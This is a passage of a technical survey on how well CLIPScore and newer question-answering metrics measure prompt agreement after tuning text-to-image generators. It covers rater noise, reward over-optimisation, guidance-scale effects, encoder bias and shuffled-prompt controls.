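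Wiles and colleagues compared four ways of collecting human judgments. Raters gave a score from 1 to 5, marked each word of the prompt as matched or not, answered a list of questions about the image, or chose between two images. Raters agreed most when using the detailed methods, with an alpha of 0.66 to 0.82 for marking words and 0.57 to 0.75 for answering questions. Alpha ranged from 0.36 to 0.78 for the five-point scale and from only 0.39 to 0.60 for choosing between two images, the most common method in tuning papers.

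Different rating methods can also favour different models. On the prompts from existing datasets, Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat Imagen when raters used the five-point scale or marked words, but Imagen won when they answered questions or compared images. On the skill-based prompts, all four methods favoured Imagen. A developer who finds that CLIPScore contradicts a user study should therefore check whether a different rating method would also have contradicted the study.

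Raters disagreed most about long prompts and prompts that require special knowledge or subjective judgment. Someone who has never seen a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, can't easily say whether a picture shows one, and it isn't obvious what makes a sculpture "futuristic".

Some rating errors have nothing to do with the prompt and are examples of the halo effect. For "A giraffe stands in the field", one rater took a point off an image that matched the prompt perfectly, and Wiles and colleagues suspect this was because the image was in greyscale.

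Human rankings of image generators also depend on the number of prompts and raters. Otani and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of their 1,000 captions and found that the ranking of four quite different generators could change by chance with fewer than 100 prompts. They recommend more than 500 prompts for comparing closely competing models. With only a few raters per image, Stable Diffusion's images sometimes appeared to match their captions better than real photographs did.

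### Can noisy ratings explain the low correlations?

Random errors in the ratings make any metric's correlation with them look lower than it is. Psychometrics has a standard correction:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the metric).

CLIPScore gives the same score each time it is run on the same image and text, so its reliability here is 1. If the observed correlation is 0.28 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.28 / √0.8 = 0.31.

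Alpha describes a single rater, while most studies average several. The average of k raters has a reliability of about

k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha).

With three raters and Otani and colleagues' alpha of 0.48 on COCO captions, the reliability is 0.73, and correcting for it raises a correlation of 0.28 to 0.33. With the alpha of 0.19 on DrawBench, the reliability is 0.41 and the correlation rises to 0.44. Only a very badly worded question would lower the reliability enough to raise the correlation much further. An alpha of 0.07, for example, gives a reliability of 0.18 and a correlation of 0.65.

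Noise in the ratings that Kasaei and colleagues used can't fully explain CLIPScore's weak correlations with them for colour and number. Apart from sampling error, no metric can correlate with a set of ratings more strongly than the square root of their reliability. DA Score's correlation with the colour ratings was 0.77, so their reliability is at least 0.77² = 0.60. Correcting for noise would therefore raise CLIPScore's colour correlation from 0.28 to at most 0.28 / 0.77 = 0.37. The same reasoning gives limits of 0.42 for number and 0.73 for texture, so noise could be lowering the texture correlation considerably. These limits are approximate because the formula was not designed for rank correlations.

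To test whether rater noise was lowering CLIPScore's correlations with human judgments, Wiles and colleagues repeated the Gecko study's analysis with only the prompts that raters judged consistently. If it was, the correlations should have risen. On the prompts from existing datasets, they fell from between 0.13 and 0.16 to between 0.08 and 0.11, and on the skill-based prompts they hardly changed. VQAScore's correlations rose in every case, by 0.02 to 0.09. Rater noise therefore explains only a small part of CLIPScore's low correlations.

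The correction removes only random error, so halo effects remain. A metric that scored attractive images higher, as the raters did, would still appear more accurate than it is.

### How many points would people notice?

A developer who sees a CLIPScore gain of, say, 0.5 needs to know whether it is large enough to matter, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of the smallest important difference for image generators.

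Wang and colleagues trained Imagen Editor once with random masks and once with masks that covered whole objects, which forced the model to rely more on the prompt. People judged the second version the better match to the prompt in 68% of comparisons, and its CLIPScore was 1.9 points higher. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because the votes cover only the most detailed type of prompt, while the scores cover all types.

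The gap in score also does not predict the size of the majority. Imagen Editor led Stable Diffusion by 1.8 points and won 78% of the votes on prompt match. It led DALL-E 2 by 2.4 points and won 77%. In the ADT study, experts judged the tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 the better match 79% of the time, though its CLIPScore was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than the base model's. For Stable Diffusion 3, tuning raised the score by 0.94 points, and experts judged the tuned version the better match 64% of the time. Halo effects may have inflated the ADT votes, but no single conversion from points to votes fits all these results.

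A rough conversion is still possible if one is willing to make an assumption. When differences in CLIPScore and in human preference follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the metric picks the preferred image with probability 0.5 + arcsin(ρ) / π. CLIPScore's 67.2% on the skill-based Gecko prompts then implies a ρ of 0.51, and its 54.4% on the other prompts implies 0.14. Now suppose tuning improves the match enough for the tuned image to win 60% of pairs. This is a shift of Φ⁻¹(0.60) = 0.25 standard deviations in human preference. If CLIPScore follows the shift as closely as it follows ordinary differences between images, then

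expected rise = ρ × 0.25 × standard deviation of the score changes.

Given the 4.3 points found for SDXL after Diffusion-DPO, CLIPScore should rise by about 0.56 points on the skill-based prompts and 0.15 on the others. Detecting these rises would take about 460 and 6,400 pairs, respectively. The assumption is strong, since tuning that fixed only left-right errors would raise CLIPScore far less, and tuning that added missing objects would raise it more.

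Noisy votes also make it harder to choose a threshold. If people truly see a better match in 70% of pairs, but one vote in five is a mistake, the recorded majority is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. Careless raters would therefore make the same improvement look smaller, and a threshold based on their votes would require too large a rise in CLIPScore for any given majority.

Absolute levels of CLIPScore are less useful for this purpose. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025), people matched video frames of infants' surroundings with what someone was saying at the time, choosing from four options. They did little better than chance when the CLIPScore was low and improved as it rose, and the paper treats 24 to 26 as the threshold for a good match. The base models in the tuning studies already average more than 30. Their scores may come from a different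 checkpoint, but either way, a developer can't use a threshold that separates related from unrelated pictures to judge whether a rise from 36.4 to 37.5 is visible.

A developer could use the anchor method to get a direct estimate. They would save several versions of a model during tuning, show people a few hundred image pairs comparing each version with the base, and plot the human majority against the change in CLIPScore. The result would hold for that generator, that kind of tuning and those prompts.

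## Scores that rise without better prompt agreement

A rise in CLIPScore is evidence of better prompt agreement only if little else could have caused it. The score can also rise because the generator was optimised for it, shares the scorer's CLIP encoder, or runs at a higher guidance scale, or because the encoder favours a particular style or wording. Some of these also improve agreement, so an evaluator has to work out how much of the rise reflects that improvement.

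### Optimising the score itself

The simplest way to raise CLIPScore is to generate ten images for each prompt and keep the one that scores highest. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) treats this as a search over the starting noise. Suppose scores for one prompt vary partly with prompt agreement and partly with something unrelated, such as the background. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed, then

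real part of the gain = share of the variance due to agreement × gain in score.

If the image with the highest CLIP score out of ten is 2.6 points above average, and prompt agreement accounts for 30% of the variance in scores, only about 0.8 points of the gain reflect better agreement. Testing on more prompts doesn't remove the rest, because choosing the highest score favours images that CLIP overrates on every prompt.

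A score stops being an independent measure once it becomes a reward. Normally the generator has no information about CLIP's errors, so a high score is some evidence of a good match. Optimising for the score pushes the generator towards images that CLIP overrates, and the score then mainly measures how well the optimisation worked. Hessel and colleagues suggested using CLIPScore as a reward for training caption generators. A developer who does the same with an image generator needs a different score to evaluate it.

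Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, pushed the score much further than selection can. Their method, DTO, leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts the noise predictions behind a single image. It calculates which changes would raise the finished image's score, makes them, and pulls the early predictions part of the way back towards the model's own to keep the image plausible. After ten rounds it keeps the best result. These are the results on 400 HPDv2 prompts with CLIPScore as the reward:

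| Generator | Version | CLIPScore | VQAScore | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Base | 29.46 | 83.94 | 29.71 | 22.33 |
| | Best of ten | 32.04 | 87.35 | 30.05 | 22.49 |
| | DTO | 45.62 | 88.60 | 29.66 | 22.32 |
| SDXL | Base | 30.78 | 82.60 | 28.19 | 22.58 |
| | Best of ten | 33.29 | 85.40 | 28.31 | 22.66 |
| | DTO | 44.46 | 87.33 | 28.40 | 22.54 |
| SD1.5 | Base | 28.98 | 70.36 | 23.48 | 20.72 |
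| | Best of ten | 32.71 | 79.47 | 24.67 | 21.04 |
| | DTO | 44.56 | 83.14 | 24.89 | 20.82 |

VQAScore, a question-answering metric, also rose for all three generators, so some of the gain is probably real. But with Stable Diffusion 3, choosing the best of ten images achieved 73% of DTO's VQAScore gain with only 16% of its CLIPScore gain. VQAScore rose by 1.3 points per CLIPScore point with best of ten, but by only 0.09 for each further CLIPScore point with DTO. VQAScore can't exceed 100, which may have limited the later gains, but SD1.5 started at 70 and shows the same pattern, with 2.4 points and then 0.3.

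A CLIPScore of 45.62 is also far outside the generator's normal range. The best of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 2.6 points implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 for images of the same prompt. DTO's average is more than nine of these standard deviations above the base model's. *SHIFT* suggested a larger standard deviation, about 4, but for other prompts.

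Zhang and colleagues argue that this is not reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage), because the other metrics stayed reasonable. The images do seem to have avoided serious damage, since HPSv2 and PickScore hardly changed. But a 16-point rise in CLIPScore would suggest a very large improvement, and no other metric showed one. VQAScore is also automatic, and its standard version processes images with a CLIP encoder, so it may share some of CLIPScore's errors. There are no human ratings of the images that DTO optimised for CLIPScore.

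For DTO with HPSv2 as the reward, two annotators rated 50 SD1.5 images per method from 1 to 5, considering quality and prompt agreement together. The base model averaged 3.00, best of ten 3.31 and DTO 3.60. The annotators evidently noticed an improvement, but it may have been in quality rather than prompt agreement. With Stable Diffusion 3, DTO raised HPSv2 by 14 points and best of ten by 2.4, but their VQAScores, 85.36 and 84.96, did not differ significantly.

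Without the step that pulls the predictions back, DTO raised SD1.5's HPSv2 even higher, from 40.75 to 44.49, but the images became visibly noisy. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of images is from real photographs, was 236, compared with 135 for the base model. CLIPScore, which DTO was not optimising, was a useful check here because it fell from the base model's 28.98 to 26.98. PickScore was not being optimised either, but like HPSv2 it did not reflect the noise. The noisy images scored 23.42 and the stable ones 23.41, both well above the base model's 20.72.

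### Training on a reward for too long

Training a generator on a preference model can also raise scores without improving prompt agreement. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro on HPS and tracked several other scores. HPS and the aesthetic score rose, while scores for correct objects and for consistency with the prompt fell. PickScore and VQAScore did not rise steadily. When they trained the generator on an object detector instead, the detector's score rose, while preference and aesthetic scores fell.

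Every reward tested led to distorted or duplicated objects, and a separate test suggests this is because the rewards often fail to penalize such flaws. The test used 202 pairs of images, each pairing an image that had these flaws with one that didn't. HPS scored the flawless image higher in only 53% of pairs, and ImageReward did so in 68%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, so training on it would do little to discourage the flaws.

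On WISE, a separate benchmark, however, the HPS-trained model had a higher consistency score than the base model (0.296 compared with 0.242). The effect on agreement therefore depends on the prompts and on who or what judges the images.

How long training runs also matters. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that PickScore, which was not used in training, rose with the reward at first but later levelled off or fell. By then the generator had begun to add unrequested people and drift towards an anime style. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows a similar case with HPSv3, a newer preference model. Given a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball, the tuned generator added a person and still got a high score. *ROCM* (2025) found that loosening the penalty for drifting from the reference model improved preference up to a point and then reduced it.

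In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPSv2 score kept rising after image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severely oversaturated colours. The paper attributes this to scoring each image relative to its group. If half the images in a group earn a reward of 0.280 and the other half 0.281, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns this tiny gap into two standard deviations, the same as it would for rewards of 0.2 and 0.3. The generator then learns as much from a meaningless difference as from a large one.

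Moderate optimisation of these scores can bring real gains in prompt agreement. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) adjusted the starting noise of the generator SDXL-Turbo in 50 steps to raise CLIP-type scores, and GenEval results improved by 6–8%. Scores on spatial relations stayed at about 24–25%, which would be expected if optimisation can improve only what the encoder captures. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) warns that a search guided by CLIPScore might reduce visual quality, while one guided by an aesthetic score might miss details of the prompt.

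### A generator that uses the scorer's encoder

Many generators encode the prompt with a CLIP text encoder, and an evaluator may use the same CLIP model to score the images. *SelfEval* (Rambhatla and Misra, 2023) compared two latent diffusion models, one using the CLIP ViT-L/14 text encoder and the other using the OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 text encoder. With either CLIP model as the scorer, the generator that shared its text encoder scored higher on all three prompt sets, so changing the scorer reversed the ranking.

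They suggest that images retain traces of the encoder that guided them. This is a hypothesis, but another result makes it more plausible. MID, a different metric built on CLIP features, gave the first generator the better score with ViT-L/14 and the second the better score with ViT-B/32, which neither generator uses.

The problem predates the use of CLIPScore on diffusion models. *DSE-GAN* (2022) notes that many earlier generators were trained against the same encoders that later evaluated them. Their images then outscored real photographs on R-precision, which measures how reliably an image can be used to find its own description. Generated images may also outscore photographs for other reasons. In the study by Ross and colleagues, the generator that used CLIP embeddings outscored photographs on Winoground captions on CLIPScore (25.0 to 21.5), but also on TIFA (71.0 to 66.8) and DSG.

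This bias should matter less for preference tuning than for ranking unrelated generators, because a tuned model usually has the same text encoder as its base, so most of the advantage should cancel. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) compares Stable Diffusion with a version trained further on images with better captions. CLIP-based R-precision, which is biased towards Stable Diffusion according to the paper, rose only from 92.8 to 93.8. Human raters judged 48% of the new version's images valid, compared with 29% for the base model. The shared encoder may have inflated both R-precision scores, but it did not create a false gain, and the metric showed little of the real improvement.

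### Stronger guidance

Raising the guidance scale can lift several scores without any tuning, as *Guidance Matters* (2026) shows. These results are for SDXL on 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts:

| Guidance scale | CLIPScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 31.01 | 28.51 | 0.845 | 22.50 | 6.112 |
| 8.9 | 31.39 | 29.05 | 0.990 | 22.64 | 6.103 |
| 13.5 | 31.56 | 28.80 | 0.909 | 22.40 | 6.003 |

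Raising the scale from 5.5 to 8.9 increased HPSv2 by 0.54, almost as much as the 0.60 SDXL gained from Diffusion-DPO in the study by Kang and colleagues. CLIPScore rose by 0.38, about a third of its gain from Diffusion-DPO. With 100 prompts, a CLIPScore difference this small could be noise, but the paper reports the same upward trend over scales from 5.5 to 20.

Some of this rise probably reflects better agreement. SDXL passed 55.8% of GenEval's checks at a guidance scale of 5.5 and between 56.1% and 59.6% at eight higher settings. But strong guidance also produces garish colours, and some preference models give higher scores for those colours alone. More vivid colours don't make a photograph match its caption any better, yet when the researchers changed only the colour saturation of 20 real photographs, HPSv2 scores rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them, and so did ImageReward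 scores.

Comparing two models at the same guidance setting doesn't fully remove the problem, because a method can strengthen guidance indirectly. *Guidance Matters* takes the direction from the prediction without the prompt to the prediction with it, and measures how far a method moves along that direction:

effective guidance scale = distance moved along that direction / distance between the two predictions.

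Z-Sampling, which alternates between removing noise and adding some back, had a nominal guidance scale of 5.5 but an effective scale of 13.5. Its HPSv2 win rate was 90% against SDXL at 5.5 and 74% against SDXL at 13.5, so only part of its advantage came from stronger guidance. The researchers also designed TDG to exploit the bias. TDG steers the image away from what the generator would produce if half the prompt were blank. When the comparison accounted for guidance, TDG's win rate fell from 63% to 53% on CLIPScore and from 62% to 48% on HPSv2.

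Neither method tunes the generator, but tuning could have a similar effect. DDSPO, for example, trains a generator away from its predictions for a shortened prompt, which resembles building TDG into the weights. A developer can check for this by generating images from the base model at several guidance scales. If the images at one of those scales match the tuned model's scores, the tuning may have done little more than changing the guidance scale would.

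### Style, stereotypes and wording

CLIP's scores reflect what usually appears together in its training data. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) scored the same pictures of medical professionals against two prompts. On average, pictures of men scored 0.02 higher than pictures of women for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". These gaps equal 2 and 6 CLIPScore points if they are plain cosines, or 0.8 and 2.4 if they include the original factor of 2.5. A generator that drew only male doctors and female nurses would score over 5% higher than a balanced one, although the prompts don't mention gender. Tuning that made a generator's images more stereotyped could therefore raise CLIPScore without improving agreement.

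Rewriting the prompt can also raise the score. *VisualPrompter* (2025) rewrites prompts so that generators handle them better, and reports the CLIPScore between each image and its rewritten prompt. That score measures how well the image matches the new text, which may differ from what the user asked for. If the rewritten prompt is longer, its length alone could raise the score, since CLIPScore tended to rise with prompt length for most of the image sources that Ross and colleagues tested. To measure a gain for the user, an evaluator has to score the old and new images against the original prompt.

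CLIPScore can also rise while image quality falls sharply. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) had models edit images repeatedly. Over five edits, the average CLIPScore rose from 3.0 to 3.2 on the paper's own scale, while human quality ratings fell by 44%. The ratings covered more than prompt agreement, so agreement may have improved, but people are unlikely to have preferred the results.

### The part of a score that ignores the prompt

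Saturated colours can raise a preference score for almost any prompt. In *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) found a way to isolate this kind of gain in scores that multiply a text embedding by an image embedding, such as PickScore and HPSv2.

They averaged the text embeddings of a large set of prompts and found that the embeddings all lean in a common direction, **V**. Each text embedding **c** then splits into a shared part and a remainder at right angles to it:

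**c** = η**V** + **c**⊥,

where η is the length of the shared part. For the same prompt, the difference in score between a tuned image **t** and a base image **b** is

gain = (**t** − **b**) · **c**⊥ + η × (**t** − **b**) · **V**.

The first term depends on the prompt's content. The second term rewards the same change in the image for every prompt, and only its size varies, through η.

A prompt at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an image at (0.5, 0, 0.866) have a cosine of 0.30. If **V** is (1, 0, 0), the whole 0.30 comes from the shared part. Moving the image to (0.6, 0, 0.8) raises the cosine to 0.36, a gain of six points on the CLIPScore scale, but brings the image no closer to anything specific to the prompt.

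Liu and colleagues found that η was above 0.6 in the preference models they examined and above 0.4 in CLIP. Images with high scores on the shared part of a preference model were detailed and well composed, while low-scoring images were dull or mostly blank. For CLIP, the high-scoring images had no obvious quality in common, and the shared part added almost nothing to the average score.

Removing the shared part made the preference models much better at matching text to images. In a test of picking the correct image for a text from 5,000 images, HPSv2's success rate rose from 42% to 68% and PickScore's from 54% to 68%. With the shared part included, an attractive image could outrank the correct one for many texts.

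PickScore and HPSv2 are therefore poor measures of prompt agreement unless an evaluator separates the two parts. A tuned model could raise either score just by making every picture more detailed. This may be a real preference gain, but it wouldn't show whether the cat is on the dog. But the separation isn't perfect. If most of the prompts used to calculate **V** ask for portraits, **V** will partly represent portrait content as well as beauty.

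The prompt-dependent part of a preference score can also be over-optimised. Liu and colleagues tuned SD1.5 on their own preference model. When the shared part of the score had full weight, the images developed similar patterns regardless of the prompt. After its weight was reduced to 0.3, the prompt-dependent score rose from 32.83 to 35.26 between steps 1,250 and 3,750, but VQAScore rose only from 87.11 to 87.24 and FID worsened from 19.6 to 24.3.

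### Scoring images against the wrong prompts

An evaluator can apply the same idea to any scorer, including ones like ImageReward that don't compare two separate embeddings. They score the tuned and base images against their own prompts, then shuffle the prompts and score the same images again. A picture of a flamingo might now be paired with a prompt about a bus. Then

prompt-specific gain = gain with the right prompts − gain with shuffled prompts.

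SDXL's PickScore rose by 0.45 after Diffusion-DPO. Suppose that, with shuffled prompts, the tuned images still scored 0.30 higher than the base images. Only 0.15 of the gain would depend on the prompts, and the rest would reflect a general change such as richer detail. If the gain with shuffled prompts were zero, the whole 0.45 would be prompt-specific.

This control matters most for preference models. When Liu and colleagues scored mismatched images and texts, CLIP's scores could be close to zero, while PickScore's stayed fairly high. After they removed the shared part, both models gave mismatched pairs scores close to zero.

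The control needs no new images, and repeating the shuffle several times reduces the noise. For CLIPScore and PickScore, averaging over every possible pairing takes hardly any computing, because it gives the same result as scoring each image against the average prompt embedding. But if some prompts ask for photographs and others for oil paintings, a tuned model that is better at painting will show a prompt-specific gain even if it draws the same objects as before. Shuffling only among prompts that ask for the same style removes that effect.

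The gain with shuffled prompts can also be negative. For example, tuning may replace a blurry animal that slightly matches many prompts with a sharp flamingo that matches only prompts about flamingos. The prompt-specific gain would then be larger than the ordinary gain, so an evaluator should report both gains.

A gain that disappears after this subtraction is poor evidence of better agreement, but one that remains could still be false. DTO optimises each image for its own prompt, so its excess CLIPScore would probably remain. A gain from drawing more nurses as women probably would too, as would one from drawing five flamingos when the prompt asks for one, if the extra birds bring the image closer to the word "flamingo". To detect these false gains, an evaluator needs people, or a scorer that doesn't share CLIP's errors, to check what the images show.

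## Whether other automatic measures detect more

If tuning taught a generator to draw three pigs instead of two, CLIPScore would probably not rise. Most newer measures of prompt agreement calculate a score from a vision-language model's answers to questions about the image. These measures agree with people better than CLIPScore does, but that doesn't mean they will detect a gain from tuning.

### One prompt, scored in different ways

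Given the prompt "a blue sheep playing with three pigs", the base model might draw only two pigs but get everything else right, while the tuned model draws all three.

VQAScore (Lin, 2024) is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" to a single question: does this image show the prompt? These models calculate a probability for every possible next word, so the score can take any value from 0 to 1.

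In TIFA, a language model splits the prompt into parts and writes a question and an expected answer for each. The example prompt gives five questions: "Is there a sheep?", "Is it blue?", "Are there pigs?", "Are there three of them?" and "Is the sheep playing with them?" The score is the share of answers that match the expected ones, so the picture with two pigs scores 4/5, or 0.80.

DSG also gives that picture 0.80. Its rule about dependent answers would lower the score only if a whole object, such as the sheep, were missing.

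Soft-TIFA, from Kamath and colleagues, asks one question about each object, attribute, count or relation in the prompt, which they call atoms. Instead of marking each answer right or wrong, it takes the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Suppose the probabilities are 0.98 for the sheep, 0.95 for blue, 0.97 for the pigs, 0.90 for playing and 0.20 for three. There are two ways to average them:

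arithmetic mean = (0.98 + 0.95 + 0.97 + 0.90 + 0.20) / 5 = 0.80

geometric mean = (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.20)^(1/5) = 0.70

The arithmetic mean estimates the share of the prompt's parts that the image shows correctly. The geometric mean drops sharply when any one part is probably wrong, so it is closer to a judgment of whether the image matches the whole prompt.

A developer can also have a general vision-language model act as a judge and write down a rating, for example from 1 to 10. These are invented scores for the two pictures:

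| Measure | Two pigs | Three pigs |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| TIFA or DSG | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Judge's rating out of 10 | 8 | 10 |

The measure with the largest rise isn't necessarily the most responsive, since its scores may also be the noisiest. But probabilities can reflect improvements too small to change an answer from wrong to right. If the tuned model draws the third pig half hidden behind the sheep, the probability for "three" might rise only from 0.20 to 0.40. TIFA's score would stay at 0.80 because the answer to that question would still be wrong, while Soft-TIFA's geometric mean would rise from 0.70 to 0.80.

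Lin objects to splitting prompts into questions because language models write bad ones. For a prompt about one person talking on the phone while another sits angrily, one DSG question was whether there was "another person", which makes little sense without the rest of the prompt. Soft-TIFA avoids this by using templates to write its questions, but this works only because its prompts also came from templates. For a prompt typed by a user, a language model would still have to write the questions.

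Questions about requested content also miss additions that the prompt didn't request. If the tuned model added a farmer and a tractor, all five answers about the sheep and pigs would stay the same. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) therefore used two checklists for their 10,000 training prompts. One had 182,000 questions about requested content, and the other had 26,000 about unwanted additions and other violations. They applied the second only to prompts that seemed to call for a literal picture, because an extra figure on a painted country road may be a reasonable creative choice.

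### Harder prompts leave more errors to correct

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 after finding that the best generators had nearly solved GenEval. The new benchmark has 800 prompts with 3 to 10 atoms each. The best of the eight generators they tested in 2025 got 85.3% of atoms right by human judgment, but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

Most of the difference between those two percentages comes from multiplying probabilities. If each atom is right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, a three-atom prompt is completely right 62% of the time and a ten-atom prompt 20%. The average over the benchmark's eight prompt lengths is 38%, close to the 35.8% that people found. If tuning raised the atom rate to 90%, the prompt rate would rise to about 52%.

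That is a gain of 14 points for whole prompts and about 5 for atoms, but marking whole prompts doesn't make the gain easier to detect. Under the same assumptions, the standard deviation for one image of a given prompt is about 47 points when marking whole prompts and 15 when marking atoms, so both gains are about 0.3 standard deviations. There is more room for improvement here because the prompts are harder. About 15% of the atoms were still wrong, whereas the best generator got only 3.3% of images wrong on GenEval's rewritten prompts. Generators released since then probably make fewer errors on these harder prompts.

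Kamath and colleagues compared the measures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. With Qwen3-VL answering the questions, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%.

These percentages overstate how well the measures would compare two images of the same prompt. Long prompts fail much more often than short ones, so a measure can get a good AUROC just by giving long prompts low scores. Suppose half the prompts are easy and succeed 60% of the time, and the other half are hard and succeed 10% of the time. A measure that ignored the image and gave every easy prompt the same high score and every hard prompt the same low score would have an AUROC of 77%, counting ties as half. It would never detect a gain from tuning, because both models get the same prompts and would therefore get the same scores.

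Average scores for whole models are more informative. On the original prompts, Soft-TIFA's arithmetic mean ranked all eight generators in the same order as people did. The gap between the weakest and strongest generators was 50.7 points in human judgments and 42.0 points by the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean reversed two of the 28 pairs of generators, ranking FLUX.1-dev too low both times, but human judgments of those pairs differed by only 1.0 and 1.3 points.

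Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 3.5 Large are closely related, so they are a better stand-in for a base model and its tuned version. Human judges found that 3.5 Large got 3.3 points more atoms right, and its Soft-TIFA arithmetic mean was 3.4 points higher. One pair isn't enough to show that this holds generally, but there is no comparable result for CLIPScore on a difference this small.

### Good rankings from a judge that often misjudges pairs

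*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on more recent generators. For each of 2,000 prompts, half in Chinese and half in English, experts compared images from two different models and chose the better match to the prompt or declared a tie. Experts judged beauty separately. The table shows how often each measure ranked a pair as the experts did (AUC, ignoring ties) and how well its average scores ranked 16 models (Spearman correlation).

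| Measure | Pairs of images | Ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| FG-CLIP 2, a newer embedding-similarity metric | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Checklist of questions | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Reasoning judge | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The reasoning judge is a vision-language model that Liang and colleagues trained further on experts' reviews. It writes an assessment, lists the errors with a penalty for each, and gives a score from 1 to 10.

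Mistakes on single pairs can average out over many prompts. Suppose a judge scores the better model's image higher in only 55% of pairs. If its score differences follow a normal distribution, the average difference over 2,000 prompts would still be more than five standard errors above zero.

But the 16 models differ from each other more than a base model and its tuned version usually do. Across the 18 models and settings in the published scores, the reasoning judge's averages range from 6.11 to 8.95. The checklist has less room to show improvement, with 13 of the 18 averages between 0.90 and 0.95 and the top two at 0.97. The AUC also leaves out pairs that the measure scored as ties. If tuning corrected an error that the checklist didn't cover, both images would get the same score, and the missed improvement would not lower the AUC.

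The earlier release of the generator Qwen-Image scored 7.44 with the reasoning judge and the later one scored 7.43, while a separate score for visual quality rose from 2.56 to 2.70. If the judge is accurate, the update improved visual quality and left prompt agreement unchanged. No separate human ratings for these two releases confirm that.

*DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) trained small judge models, with two and four billion parameters, to imitate the much larger vision-language model Qwen3-VL-235B without using human ratings. Given a prompt and an image, DynEval generates questions and scores each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings in six datasets. The Soft-TIFA column gives results for the GenEval 2 scorer with an eight-billion-parameter model.

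| Dataset | CLIPScore | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA | DynEval-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| TIFA | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| RichHF | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GenEval | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| EvalMi | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| T2I-Eval-Bench | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

CLIPScore ranks last on every dataset. Soft-TIFA beats VQAScore on its own benchmark but not on GenAI-Bench, whose prompts come from professional designers and don't follow a template.

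Despite its high correlations, DynEval may not be the best measure of prompt agreement after tuning, because half of its overall score is for image quality and even the agreement half includes questions about distortions such as fused or floating objects. A tuned model that drew cleaner hands could score higher on both halves without following its prompts any better. The quality questions also depend on what is in the image, so they differ between the base and tuned images. To measure agreement alone, a developer would need to use only the questions about the prompt's content and keep them the same for both models.

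### A small case with human counts

*PiCo* (Xie, Zhuang and Gao, 2025) compares ways of getting Stable Diffusion 2.1 to draw two objects with the right attributes, such as a blue apple and a green vase. The PiCo method and most of the others change the generation process without further training, but GORS fine-tunes the generator. People looked at 500 images per method and counted how many of the two objects in each image were right. The automatic scores come from 4,000 images per method.

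| Method | CLIPScore | VQAScore | Both objects right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16.24 | 0.45 | 34.7% |
| BoxDiff | 16.22 | 0.42 | 35.7% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 16.35 | 0.47 | 38.0% |
| Magnet | 16.29 | 0.43 | 38.3% |
| GORS | 16.32 | 0.45 | 39.5% |
| PiCo | 16.26 | 0.50 | 41.8% |

At first sight, VQAScore does much better than CLIPScore. PiCo ranks fourth on CLIPScore, where the scores range only from 16.2 to 16.4, and first on VQAScore, where they range from 0.42 to 0.50. People also preferred PiCo to the original model when they compared the two for prompt agreement, with PiCo winning 51.7% of the time and losing 20.8%.

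The other four methods all had a higher human count than the original model, but VQAScore rose for only one of them, stayed the same for GORS, and fell for BoxDiff and Magnet. CLIPScore rose for three of the four. Across all six rows, the correlation with the human count is 0.69 for VQAScore and 0.41 for CLIPScore, but six rows are far too few to show which score tracks the human count better.

The human counts are noisy as well. With 500 images per method, the standard error of a difference is about 3 points, so PiCo's gain of 7.1 is fairly convincing, GORS's gain of 4.8 is doubtful and BoxDiff's gain of 1.0 could easily be chance. CLIPScore's changes, all 0.11 or less, could be chance too. VQAScore therefore agrees with the human counts on one clear improvement, but it may have missed a real gain from GORS fine-tuning.

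### Tuned models and their bases

Li, Chen and colleagues measured an 8.2-point gain in Soft-TIFA for SD3.5-M, which is the best evidence that Soft-TIFA responds to tuning. Noise can't explain a gain that large, but people would still have to confirm that it reflects better agreement between image and text.

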